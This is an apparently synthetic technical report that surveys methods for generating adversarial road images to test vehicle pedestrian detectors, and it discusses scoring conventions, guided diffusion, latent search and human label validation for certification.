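# Generated adversarial images, checked by people, as certification tests for vehicle perception

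## The proposal and the concepts it rests on

An automated vehicle uses a detector, a model trained on labelled pictures, to find people, cars and other objects in its camera images. Before the vehicle goes on sale, somebody has to judge whether its detector is good enough for the road, and that requires test images. One proposal is to generate some of them. Engineers would steer a generative model towards realistic road scenes that the detector gets wrong, and people would then report what each scene shows.

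Suppose one of these generated images shows a pedestrian at dusk, standing behind a parked van that hides her from the waist down. The detector under test draws a box around the van but not around her. Under what conditions should that miss count against the vehicle's approval?

In this report, a generated adversarial image is a generator's output that someone selected because the detector under test gets it wrong. Researchers already make images of roughly this kind. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, covers CADiffusion, a method that edits road images with a diffusion model (a generator that builds a picture out of noise in many small steps). A text prompt sets the change, a mask confines it to part of the picture, and an edge map preserves the road's geometry while the edit disrupts lane detection. On the regulatory side, a United Nations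 forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### What a detector puts out, and how testers score it

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a class (pedestrian, car, cyclist), a rectangular box and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The raw output usually contains several overlapping boxes for one object, so a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score and drops its near-duplicates. A confidence threshold chosen by engineers then removes boxes with lower scores.

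Testers compare what remains with boxes that annotators have drawn. They measure the fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

According to *Beyond Few-shot Object Detection* (2024), a box is a hit if its confidence is above a threshold, its class is right, and its IoU is above a separate threshold. Testers often set the IoU threshold at 0.5, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). A miss, or false negative, is an annotated object that no surviving box matches. A false detection, or false positive, is a box with no object to match, or a second box on an object that already has one. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that nobody counts correct absences because boxes could go in any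 number of empty places. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by hits plus misses.

These conventions can decide whether a pedestrian partly hidden behind a van counts as detected. In CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for street scenes, the annotated box covers the whole body, including any hidden part. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 80 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector draws a perfect box around her visible upper half, 80 by 100. The two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 16,000, so the IoU is exactly 0.5. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, require more than 0.5, so she counts as missed and the box around her counts as a false detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, accept 0.5 or more, so she counts as found, even though the vehicle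 has the same information in both cases.

The confidence threshold moves the result much further. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from street scenes in 31 European cities and recorded the miss rate at four thresholds. Four of the eight came out like this (per cent missed):

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 10.8 |
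| F2DNet | 3.6 | 11.4 | 20.1 | 39.5 |
| YOLOv12-S (general-purpose) | 5.9 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 62.0 |
| ALFNet | 7.2 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 60.6 |

At a threshold of zero the detector keeps every box, however doubtful, so the low miss rates in that column come with false detections. A test therefore has to fix the threshold before anyone generates an image, or the maker could turn a failure into a pass by lowering the threshold.

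Detectors also often miss partly hidden pedestrians in ordinary photographs. At a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for upper-body joints and 4.7 for parts of the head. They name low, wide obstacles such as vehicles as the typical cause. In the CityPersons results that Feifel and colleagues collected, published detectors had average miss rates of roughly 9 to 11 per cent on the "reasonable" subset, where at least 65 per cent of the body is visible, and 33 to 53 per cent on heavily hidden pedestrians. It would therefore be unsurprising for a detector to miss the woman behind the van, and the usual headline figure, which covers only the "reasonable" subset, would not include her.

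Feifel and colleagues object to that headline figure because it can leave out people standing directly in front of the vehicle. They instead define a foreground of clearly visible pedestrians at least 190 pixels tall, which corresponds to about 22 metres, their estimate of the emergency braking distance at 30 km/h. Even with the confidence threshold at 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors they trained missed a pedestrian in this group. At 200 pixels, the woman at dusk is near enough to qualify, but Feifel and colleagues put people partly hidden by cars in a separate category. The standard measures do not address whether she ought to count, which is a question about driving. IoU, average precision and recall are popular because they suit any task, but according to *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), they do not adequately assess whether detection is good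 enough for safe driving.

### Adversarial examples, with and without an original

Most research on adversarial examples starts from an existing picture and changes it very slightly. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote down that form and a broader one in the same notation. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of legitimate images, those that look realistic to people. A classifier $f$ assigns one of $K$ classes to any image. An oracle $o$ gives the true class of a legitimate image, and the oracle is a human observer. With $\mathcal{T}$ a set of test images and $\epsilon$ a small number, the perturbation-based adversarial examples are

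$$A_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \text{and}\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

In words, the classifier labels the original $x'$ correctly and the altered copy $x$ incorrectly, although a person would give both the same label. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the permitted copies as a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original. Conveniently, no person has to label $x$, because the original came with a label and the copy is nearly the same picture.

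The unrestricted form drops the original:

$$A_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

This set contains every legitimate image on which the classifier and the human observer disagree. The definition doesn't require an attacker or a generator, so the set also includes every member of $A_p$ and any ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong. This breadth seems right for road approval, because a pedestrian is in equal danger whether or not anyone designed the scene.

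An image generated without an original, though, has no existing label to inherit. Song and colleagues produce an image $x = g(z, y)$ by giving a generator $g$ random numbers $z$ and an intended label $y$, the class the procedure assumes the image shows. They then search for values of $z$ at which $f(x) \ne y$. The search establishes that the classifier's output differs from the intended label, but $x$ belongs to $A_u$ only if that output differs from the human label, $o(x)$. The two conditions are equivalent only when $o(x) = y$. If the search has distorted the woman behind the van into something people would call a folded parasol, a detector that reports no pedestrian is right.

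In practice, the oracle is a procedure for collecting people's answers. Song and colleagues showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority vote. Workers could click "N/A" if an image looked illegitimate or fitted no class. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for a contest, under which every judge must find the image unambiguous and give it the same class, and the model must be wrong with high confidence. An image that only three of five people call a pedestrian would pass a majority vote but not this stricter rule.

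Both definitions concern classifiers, which give one answer per image. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan adapted them to detectors. Their human observer $o$ can also answer $\nu$, meaning a natural object outside the $K$ classes, and their detector $d$ can output $\bot$, meaning nothing detected. They looked for false detections, where $o(x) = \nu$ and $d(x)$ is one of the classes, and generated logos that a detector classified as traffic signs. The woman at dusk is the reverse case, with $o(x) = \text{pedestrian}$ and $d(x) = \bot$.

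Scoring carries over less easily, because a street scene holds many objects and each needs a box. A person who confirms that the picture contains a pedestrian supplies the class, but the box has to come from an annotator or from the layout the generator followed. The demand for high confidence is also harder to carry over. Brown and colleagues give the example of a vision system that is confident there is no person in front of a self-driving car, but a missed object has no confidence score. A tester could look up the highest-scoring box that fell below the threshold, but would then have to decide how low its score must be for the miss to count as confident.

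### Three meanings of certification

For the question about the pedestrian, certification means approval by an authority. Under European Union vehicle law (EUR-Lex, 2024), type-approval is the procedure by which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, or a type of vehicle system or component, meets the applicable requirements.

Engineers also use "certification" when an assessor confirms that a product or development process conforms to a published standard. Yan and Yin connect adversarial examples with one field covered by such standards, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which deals with hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. Conformity to a standard can support an approval but is not itself an approval. It also differs from the "certificate of conformity" in *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018),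 which is the manufacturer's document stating that a finished vehicle matches the approved type.

In machine learning a certificate is a mathematical proof about a model. Randomised smoothing, which Yan and Yin describe, adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times over and takes the class that the classifier returns most often. If that class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, the answer stays the same for every alteration smaller than

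$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Take $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Then $R$ is about 1.16, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Over a colour image of 1024 by 2048 pixels, an even change of that size shifts each value by roughly an eighth of one step on the usual 256-step scale. Parking a van in front of somebody is far outside it.

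Song and colleagues showed the gap by experiment. They used a classifier of handwritten digits with a proof that perturbations up to size 0.1 would succeed at most 5.8 per cent of the time. They generated new digits that this classifier got wrong, and human labellers assigned 88.8 per cent of them to the intended class. As they note, this does not contradict the proof, because it covers only altered copies of existing images and the new digits had no original. For the same reason, such a proof would not rule out an error on the image of the woman at dusk.

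### Four uses of a test set

A manufacturer or an authority could use a collection of generated adversarial images to find faults, check that repaired faults stay repaired, decide whether a detector passes, or estimate how often it fails.

Brown and colleagues' contest combines the first three. Defenders submit models that must tell birds from bicycles or abstain, and attackers with full access to a model look for any plain image that it gets wrong. One such image is enough to break the model, just as one is enough for an engineer hunting faults. Each new model must also withstand every adversarial image from earlier rounds, so old faults cannot return unnoticed. The main prize goes to the first model that nobody breaks in 90 days, which makes the contest a gate. Brown and colleagues expected that many entrants would do well against a fixed list of attacks by tailoring their models to it.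 A detector maker who knows the images in an approval test could tailor its detector to them in the same way.

In the contest, attackers search for the worst case, so it was not built to estimate a failure rate. Brown and colleagues distinguish worst-case performance from expected performance, which is the average over ordinary inputs. Song and colleagues' image set was designed so that the classifiers they attacked got every image wrong. The 100 per cent failure rate therefore results from how the images were chosen and doesn't measure how often the failure would occur in traffic.

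### What would have to hold

The image of the woman behind the van counts against approval only if several conditions hold. The generator must have worked under limits that keep the image a plausible scene from the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic in which its maker intends it to drive. The image must be valid, meaning that people can confidently give it a label from the task's set of classes, and their label must match the intended one (label preservation). Their agreement must come from what the image shows, not from a leading question or too small a sample of people.

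If labellers who have clear instructions and make no careless mistakes still disagree about whether the shape at the van's edge is a person, the image is ambiguous, and the detector's failure to report a person is not a clear error. If they all see a person, but the generator has left a smear along her outline that no real camera would record, the detector may have missed her because of that artefact. A detector error is genuine only if the image is valid and unambiguous and people confirm its label, and even a genuine error counts for little if an artefact caused it.

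It must also be reasonable to include her in the pass mark, the performance that a detector must reach on the test set. This depends partly on what human drivers would see in the same view. The failure must transfer, meaning that the detector also misses matching pedestrians behind real vans at dusk. Somebody must be able to state what a set of deliberately selected failures proves about the detector as a whole. And the approval rules must allow such evidence, either as a test with a pass mark or as part of a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its stated use.

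## How a constrained generator finds images that a detector gets wrong

An engineer finds a generated adversarial image by varying a generator's output until the detector under test gets an image wrong. The search needs a constraint, because with full control over the pixels it tends to end in noise. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) ran the same kind of optimisation over raw pixels and over the inputs of a generative model of handwritten digits. The two images scored about equally well on the target measure, but the one from raw pixels looked like static and the other looked like a digit.

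Latent search is constrained to images that a trained generator can produce. Guided diffusion steers an image towards one the detector gets wrong as the image forms from noise. Controlled editing changes one property of a scene and keeps the rest the same. Researchers developed much of this on classifiers of digits, faces and everyday objects. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies, most of them on scenario-based testing, where a driving system has to handle a traffic situation, typically in a simulator.

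### Latent search

Song and colleagues (2018) used a generative adversarial network to create unrestricted adversarial examples. In such a network, a generator $g$ turns random numbers $z$, called the latent code, into images. The generator learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real, while the second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. Their version adds an auxiliary classifier $c$, which predicts the class of each image.

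To attack a classifier $f$, they pick a class $y_s$ for the image to show, a wrong class $y_t$ for $f$ to output and a random starting code $z^0$. They then adjust $z$ to lower a total loss of $L_{\text{fool}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{near}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{class}}$, whose terms are

$$L_{\text{fool}} = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z,y_s)),$$

$$L_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\},$$

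$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log c(y_s \mid g(z,y_s)).$$

$L_{\text{fool}}$ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. $L_{\text{near}}$ is zero while each of the $m$ numbers in the code stays within $\epsilon$ of its starting value, and it grows as any of them moves further beyond that limit. Song and colleagues included this term for variety, because the search might otherwise produce the same picture every time. $L_{\text{class}}$ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident in the intended class. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms.

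The intended label is the class $y_s$ given to the generator, and the auxiliary classifier $c$ is a safeguard. The safeguard is imperfect because the search optimises against $c$ as well as $f$, so it can produce an image that $c$ assigns to the intended class but people do not.

Song and colleagues also explain why suitable codes should be easy to find. Suppose the classifier's score is roughly linear in the latent code, $s(g(z)) \approx w \cdot z + b$. Shifting each number in the code by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign then changes the score by about $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. With 100 numbers, weights of about 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the score rises by about 10, although each number changes by only 0.1.

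To check the workers' reliability, they were first paid to label ordinary handwritten digits, and their majority vote matched the known label 99.6 per cent of the time, so careless clicking explains little of the later results. The "success rate" is the share of generated images that workers assigned to the intended class. It was 88.8 per cent, based on 1,000 images per digit, and 86.6 per cent against a second classifier with proven robustness. The rate varied widely by digit. Workers recognised images meant to show an 8 more than 96 per cent of the time, but recognised images meant to show a 1 only 57.3 per cent of the time for one classifier and 48.3 per cent for the other, perhaps because a small change can make a single stroke look like something else.

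In a further experiment, Song and colleagues chose the wrong class in advance and made 100 images for each pair of classes. People confirmed 85.2 per cent of the handwritten digits, 84.2 per cent of digits in the style of house-number photographs and 91.1 per cent of faces sorted by gender. The researchers had picked these tasks because labellers find them easier and less ambiguous than sets with more complicated classes, but a street at dusk is not so easy to label.

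People can recognise the class of a generated image without mistaking it for a real one. When workers saw a generated digit beside a real digit, they picked out the generated one in 76.8 per cent of cases for one classifier and 78.2 per cent for the other, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

The errors were also largely specific to the classifier under attack. Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on images that people had validated and that one classifier had always got wrong. When the images had no added pixel noise, the five classified between 77.1 and 95.1 per cent of them correctly. If detectors behave similarly, an approval authority would have to repeat the search for each detector, or accept that a fixed set of images is a much harder test for some detectors than for others.

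Kang and colleagues search without gradients. Their generative model is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. In one experiment, they changed one number at a time by a random amount and kept the change if it brought the score closer to the target. They also look for "border images", whose class is unclear even to people. Such images can reveal where a network is uncertain, but they are unsuitable for a pass/fail test because no answer can be marked wrong.

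Another variant constrains what happens inside the generator. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, generate a fresh image of a requested class and then add small values to the outputs of the generator's first six layers (of 18). Those early layers govern features such as an object's shape and position. The limit is $\|p\|_2 < \epsilon$, where $p$ collects all the added values. They count a failure only if the classifier prefers a chosen wrong class $y_t$ by a margin $k$:

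$$f_{y_t}(x) - \max_{y \ne y_t} f_y(x) > k.$$

They also planted faults in classifiers, such as making a network tell castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. They report that their method found these faults and existing methods did not. Finding a planted fault is good evidence that a search can find something wrong with a model, because the experimenter knows the fault is there.

### Guided diffusion

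A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, engineers mix an image $x_0$ with random noise $\eta$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as the step number $t$ grows, and the network learns to estimate the noise. In ordinary classifier guidance, each step of generation removes some noise and adds a nudge along the gradient of a classifier's score, the direction of change that raises the score for the wanted class fastest. An adversarial version nudges the picture towards a wrong answer from the model under test.

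*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a constrained generator to find images that classifiers get wrong. At each step, the method denoises the picture as usual, then alters it to increase the classifier's error. It keeps the change within a radius smaller than that step's noise level so that later denoising can remove conspicuous traces. For images of everyday objects, it used 400 denoising steps with up to 25 alterations in each, or as many as 10,000 gradient calculations per image.

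If they start from a photograph, they finish each step by blending some of it back in:

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1} + (1-M) \odot \hat{x}_{t-1}.$$

Here $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ is the attacked picture, $x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1}$ is the photograph with a matching amount of noise, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is close to 1 where the photograph should be preserved. It comes from Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions that a classifier's output for a class depends on. The intended label is the photograph's own label, or the requested class if there is no photograph. Since the mask comes from the classifier under attack, it preserves whatever that classifier relies on, which may not match the object's outline.

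An object's surroundings can strongly affect how a classifier labels it. *NatADiff* (2025) shows a photograph of a school bus that a classifier misclassifies as a snowplow. The gradient towards "snowplow" concentrates on the bus and the snowbanks beside the road, so guidance along it would strengthen the snowbanks.

On faces, Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 99.1 per cent for images made from scratch, against 91.1 per cent for the latent search. These rates may not be comparable, because the lower one equals the rate that Song and colleagues obtained after human labelling, whereas Chen and colleagues judge success by the classifier's output. On 1,000 photographs of everyday objects, their attack reduced the accuracy of three classifiers trained to resist attack to between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent. Their pictures scored better than those of competing attacks on automatic measures of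 similarity to the originals and to real images in general.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes other ways to apply the adversarial term. One method guides both the denoising steps and the choice of noise. Another reweights each step by a classifier's score, without extra training. A third aims for images on the boundary between the true class and the wrong one, so that they resemble naturally occurring mistakes. This carries some of the risk of Kang and colleagues' border images, because an image on the classifier's boundary may also be hard for people to classify.

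Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, applied guided diffusion to vehicle perception. They start from a seed picture of one object, such as a white car. A segmentation model outlines the car, and they invert the outline to get an environment mask that covers everything else. An inpainting model then repaints the masked area to match a text prompt describing, for example, an autumn scene with yellow foliage, and leaves the car unchanged. A negative prompt discourages cartoons and poor-quality images.

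The detector enters through the noise. At each denoising step, Zarei and colleagues compute a detection loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{od}}$, which combines errors in class and box position, and shift the noise in the direction that increases it:

$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \eta + \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{od}}}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \eta}.$$

In this formula $z_t$ is the unfinished picture in the model's compressed form, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

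The seed picture supplies the intended label, since the same car is still in the same place. Zarei and colleagues argue that any detection error must therefore come from the environment. In the example of the woman behind the van, the procedure would keep both of them and replace the street, sky and weather. But when the model fills in night around an object photographed by day, the object keeps its daylight shading, which a real camera wouldn't record at night. The detector could then miss the object because of this artefact.

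They report that 6.58 per cent of their generated images caused a failure, meaning a missed object, a false detection or a wrong class. They do not say how many images this percentage covers. One table describes 76 generated car images, and five failures in 76 would be 6.58 per cent. But they also analyse 81 failing car images and 11 failing truck images, which would require about 1,400 generated images at the same rate. If the base is 76, the rate comes from only five failures, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 15 per cent. They also give no failure rate for the same prompts without the detector's gradient, so it is unclear how much the guidance contributed. In the table of 76, the mean confidence for the correct car detection was 0.91.

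The evidence that the images are realistic is even weaker. Zarei and colleagues report no study in which people rated the images or labelled their contents. People evaluated only the automatically written captions that explain each failure. Zarei and colleagues instead measured how similar the images were to the seed picture, found no significant difference between failing and non-failing images, and concluded that the failing ones were not highly unrealistic compared with the rest. But the result would be the same if both groups were equally unrealistic, and a real photograph of a different road would score as very dissimilar from the seed. Zarei and colleagues also mention uneven road markings and unnatural text or objects in some images.

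The failures persisted when the car in a failing image was recoloured or the season was changed to winter, and in video frames generated from a failing image. This makes it less likely that a one-off quirk of the pixels caused them, but an artefact in the first image could carry over to every image made from it.

### Controlled editing

In controlled editing, an engineer chooses which property to change before generating the image, whereas with latent search or guided diffusion the engineer has to look at the result to find out what changed. For example, an engineer could change the van in front of the woman from white to blue and keep everything else the same. If the detector finds her behind the white van but misses her behind the blue one, the colour is the likely cause.

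Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, start from a written requirement with a precondition $\phi_x$ on the image and a postcondition $\phi_y$ on the model's output. One example for a driving model is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the model will not accelerate. A domain expert lists features that should make no difference, such as the colour and type of the vehicle ahead. For a model $N$, an image $x$ and an edit $\Delta(x,a)$ to a feature $a$, the model has to satisfy

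$$(\phi_x(x) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(x))) \Rightarrow (\phi_x(\Delta(x,a)) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(\Delta(x,a)))).$$

In words, if the model meets the requirement on the original, it must also meet it on the edited copy.

An image-editing diffusion model makes each change by following a text instruction to alter one feature and preserve the rest of the scene. The search proceeds over successive rounds of images, without using the gradient of the model under test. After each round, a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, compares failing copies with their originals and describes what changed. Software groups the descriptions, and the next round concentrates on those that recur. For the 10-metre requirement, the search narrowed from the vehicle ahead to its colour, and then to blue, green and teal, the last of which was not on the expert's list. Among vehicle types, trucks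 accounted for the most failures.

Mozumder and colleagues tested a model that steers and accelerates a simulated car, a detector on an experimental NASA rover and a model that marks large rocks on Mars. For each requirement, they took 100 images that the model handled correctly and edited each one 10 times per feature. Changing the background caused no violations in 4,000 edited images across four of the driving requirements, including the 10-metre one. Background changes did cause failures in the rover's detector, which has to label traffic cones and pedestrians in the rover's path.

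Each edited image keeps the intended label of its starting image, on the assumption that the edited feature doesn't affect the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues leave that judgement to the expert, but note that if the requirement forbids passing a stopped school bus, an edit that turns the bus into a saloon car removes the reason for the rule. The editor can also make changes that weren't in the instruction. For a requirement that the car accelerate at a green light with no vehicle close ahead, some background edits produced pictures that failed an automatic check of the precondition. If an edit has removed the green light, a model that keeps the car still is right. In the driving and rover tests, the starting images were also generated, so each picture had passed through two generative models before reaching the tested model.

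A mask limits edits more firmly than a text instruction does. *AutoMT* (2025) describes a system that adds or replaces objects in driving images with an inpainting model, which receives a prompt and a mask of the region it may edit. A segmentation model draws the mask by sorting pixels into classes such as person, car and bicycle. The system then runs metamorphic tests, which check how the output changes between the original and edited images and so do not need a full set of correct outputs for the new image.

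### Why detection is harder than classification

The search has to combine the many boxes a detector returns into a single number, whereas a classifier gives one answer per image, so an engineer can steer towards one wrong answer and check one label.

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, describe what this does to the search. Their method, HyNeA, attaches a small trainable network to a diffusion model whose own parameters stay fixed. For driving, it first generates a road scene that follows a segmentation map, a plan that assigns each region to road, vehicle, building and so on. It then adjusts the attached network over 2,500 steps, for that one scene, to minimise

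$$\mathcal{L} = \|A-B\|_F + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathrm{CE}(\hat{y}_d, y_t).$$

The first term measures the pixel difference between the original scene $A$ and the altered scene $B$. The second is the average classification loss over $D$ detections, which falls as the predicted classes move towards the chosen wrong class $y_t$.

A detector can output thousands of candidate boxes. If the search averages over 5,000 of them, the box around a pedestrian contributes one five-thousandth of the average, so the search has almost no control over that box. Weissl and colleagues therefore keep only the five most confident detections. This makes the optimisation workable, but on a busy street a half-hidden woman at dusk is unlikely to be among those five, so the search would concentrate on the cars around her.

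Their failure measure has a related weakness. It compares the classes of the top five detections before and after the change, rank by rank. If a car and a pedestrian swap ranks, the measure records two errors although the detector still finds both. It also does not account for where the boxes are. HyNeA accepts a starting scene as valid only if the detector under test reports the requested class among its top five detections, so the search excludes any pedestrian the detector misses from the start.

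Box positions cause trouble of their own. Suppose the layout gives the woman a box 80 pixels wide and the generator draws her $s$ pixels to one side of it. A detector that locates her perfectly then has an IoU with the layout box of

$$\frac{80-s}{80+s},$$

which drops below 0.5 once $s$ exceeds 26.7 pixels. For a more distant pedestrian only 20 pixels wide, a shift of 7 pixels is enough to turn a perfect detection into a miss and a false detection. *DriveFlow* (2025), a study of image generation for training vehicle detectors, warns that general-purpose editing methods can misalign or omit objects. If the editor has dropped the pedestrian and her box remains on file, the detector gets a miss for correctly reporting nobody.

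Generators also add things that nobody asked for. Suppose the inpainting model in AUTHENTICATION paints a second car in the distance. The seed picture's label lists only one car, so a correct detection of the second would count as false. Among the 81 failing car images that Zarei and colleagues analysed, 27 had false detections, often around trees and signs. A labeller would have to inspect the whole scene, not only the original car, to confirm those errors. Smaller changes are easier to overlook. For example, in *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), a system for editing driving videos from text, the refinement step that removes visual flaws also slightly alters the lane structure.

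### What a constraint buys and what it costs

| Work | What the search varies | What limits the image | Source of the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Latent code | Distance from the starting code; auxiliary classifier | Class given to the generator |
| Dunn and colleagues | Values inside the generator | Total size of the added values | Class given to the generator |
| Chen and colleagues | Picture at each denoising step | Size of each alteration; mask | Photograph's label or requested class |
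| Zarei and colleagues | Noise | Object's pixels stay fixed | Seed picture |
| Weissl and colleagues | Weights of an attached network | Segmentation map; distance from the first scene | Requested class, confirmed by the detector |
| Mozumder and colleagues | Named feature | Text instruction to preserve the rest | Starting image's precondition |

A tight constraint makes it more likely that the intended label still holds, but the search finds fewer failures. Song and colleagues' figures for ordinary pixel perturbations show this trade-off. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker's success rate was provably at most 35.0 per cent against one classifier and 5.8 per cent against the other. When Song and colleagues raised the limit to 0.31 for the first classifier and 0.2 for the second, the success rates rose to 86.0 and 83.5 per cent. But people shown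 one of these images beside an unmodified one picked out the altered digit in 92.9 and 87.6 per cent of cases.

More computation can partly offset the drawbacks of a tight limit. Dunn and colleagues note that people judged around 80 per cent of the tests to keep their original label, and that a stricter limit would raise this share if the search spent longer on each test.

The size of the permitted change isn't the only thing that matters, though. For the 10-metre requirement, Mozumder and colleagues got no failures from 1,000 images with new backgrounds, but they did get failures by changing the colour of one vehicle, which covers far less of the picture. A tightly constrained generator can therefore still find failures if it is free to change a feature that the model wrongly relies on. An engineer who holds that feature fixed will find nothing and may conclude that the model is sound.

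These studies also count yield differently. The 6.58 per cent that Zarei and colleagues report is the share of generated images on which the detector failed, with no human check of the label. Song and colleagues' 88.8 per cent is the share of failures whose label people confirmed, and it leaves out how many attempts the search needed. An engineer who wants to know how many usable test images a generator will deliver needs both numbers:

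$$P(\text{usable}) = P(\text{apparent failure}) \times P(\text{label holds} \mid \text{apparent failure}).$$

The second factor can be much lower than the share of all generated images that keep their label. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 street scenes with a pedestrian and spoils the pedestrian beyond recognition in only 200. The detector misses the pedestrian in 98 of the 9,800 good images (1 per cent) and reports no pedestrian in 180 of the 200 spoiled ones (90 per cent). The search therefore returns 278 apparent failures, and the detector is wrong in only 35 per cent of them, although 98 per cent of the generator's output was fine. Checking a random sample of the output would not reveal this problem, so people have to label the apparent failures.

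## Whether generated images still show what their labels say

Several research groups have asked people to label generated images that a model got wrong, mostly pictures of digits and everyday objects. People's labels matched the intended ones for anywhere from a few per cent of these images to all of them.

### Realism, validity and label preservation

An image is realistic if it looks as though a camera took it, and valid if people can confidently assign it to one of the classifier's classes. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic but is valid because people still recognise it as an animal. A photograph of a car is realistic but invalid for a classifier of animals, because none of the classes fits. Ordinary software can reject invalid input, as a square-root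 function rejects a negative number, but an image classifier accepts any picture of the right dimensions, so it will label the car as an animal.

An image can be realistic and valid but still have the wrong label. In Riccio and Tonella's study, one generator was supposed to make a house number showing a 5 but made one that people read as a 1.

If the generator draws the woman behind the van in flat colours like a cartoon, people still see a pedestrian, so the image loses only realism. If it turns her into a convincing cyclist, the scene is realistic and valid, but the label is wrong and a detector that reports a cyclist is right. If it leaves a grey blur that nobody can identify, that part of the picture is invalid, however good the street around it looks.

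### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella compared five generators on three kinds of images: handwritten digits, house numbers cropped from street photographs, and ImageNet photographs of everyday objects. Two of the generators alter the pixels of an existing image. DeepXplore changes the brightness, adds a patch of random pixels or blacks out squares, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Two others, SINVAD by Kang and colleagues and a method by Dunn and colleagues, search inside a generative model. Dunn's method does this by changing values in the model's early layers. The fifth, DeepJanus, converts a digit into a vector drawing, moves the drawing's control points and converts it back to pixels. Riccio and Tonella found no suitable drawing model for everyday objects, so they used DeepJanus only on digits.

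Every image had to make a trained classifier output a label other than the intended one. Each generator supplied 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, all meant to show a 5, and each of the four that could handle ImageNet also supplied 20 pictures meant to show a pizza. Two paid workers judged each of the 1,080 images, and all 220 workers had to pass an attention check. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or said there was no digit. For pizzas, they chose between pizza, the classifier's output, another real object, and no real object. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two workers disagreed about validity.

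The table gives the percentage of images that people found valid, followed by the percentage of those valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| SINVAD | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Dunn and colleagues' method | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
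| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

On house numbers, only 38 per cent of valid images kept their label on average. The two workers agreed about the validity of 74 of SINVAD's 100 images and judged 67 of them valid, but only about six of those 67 still showed a 5. Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD's images stop matching their labels because, unlike Dunn and colleagues' method, SINVAD does not keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

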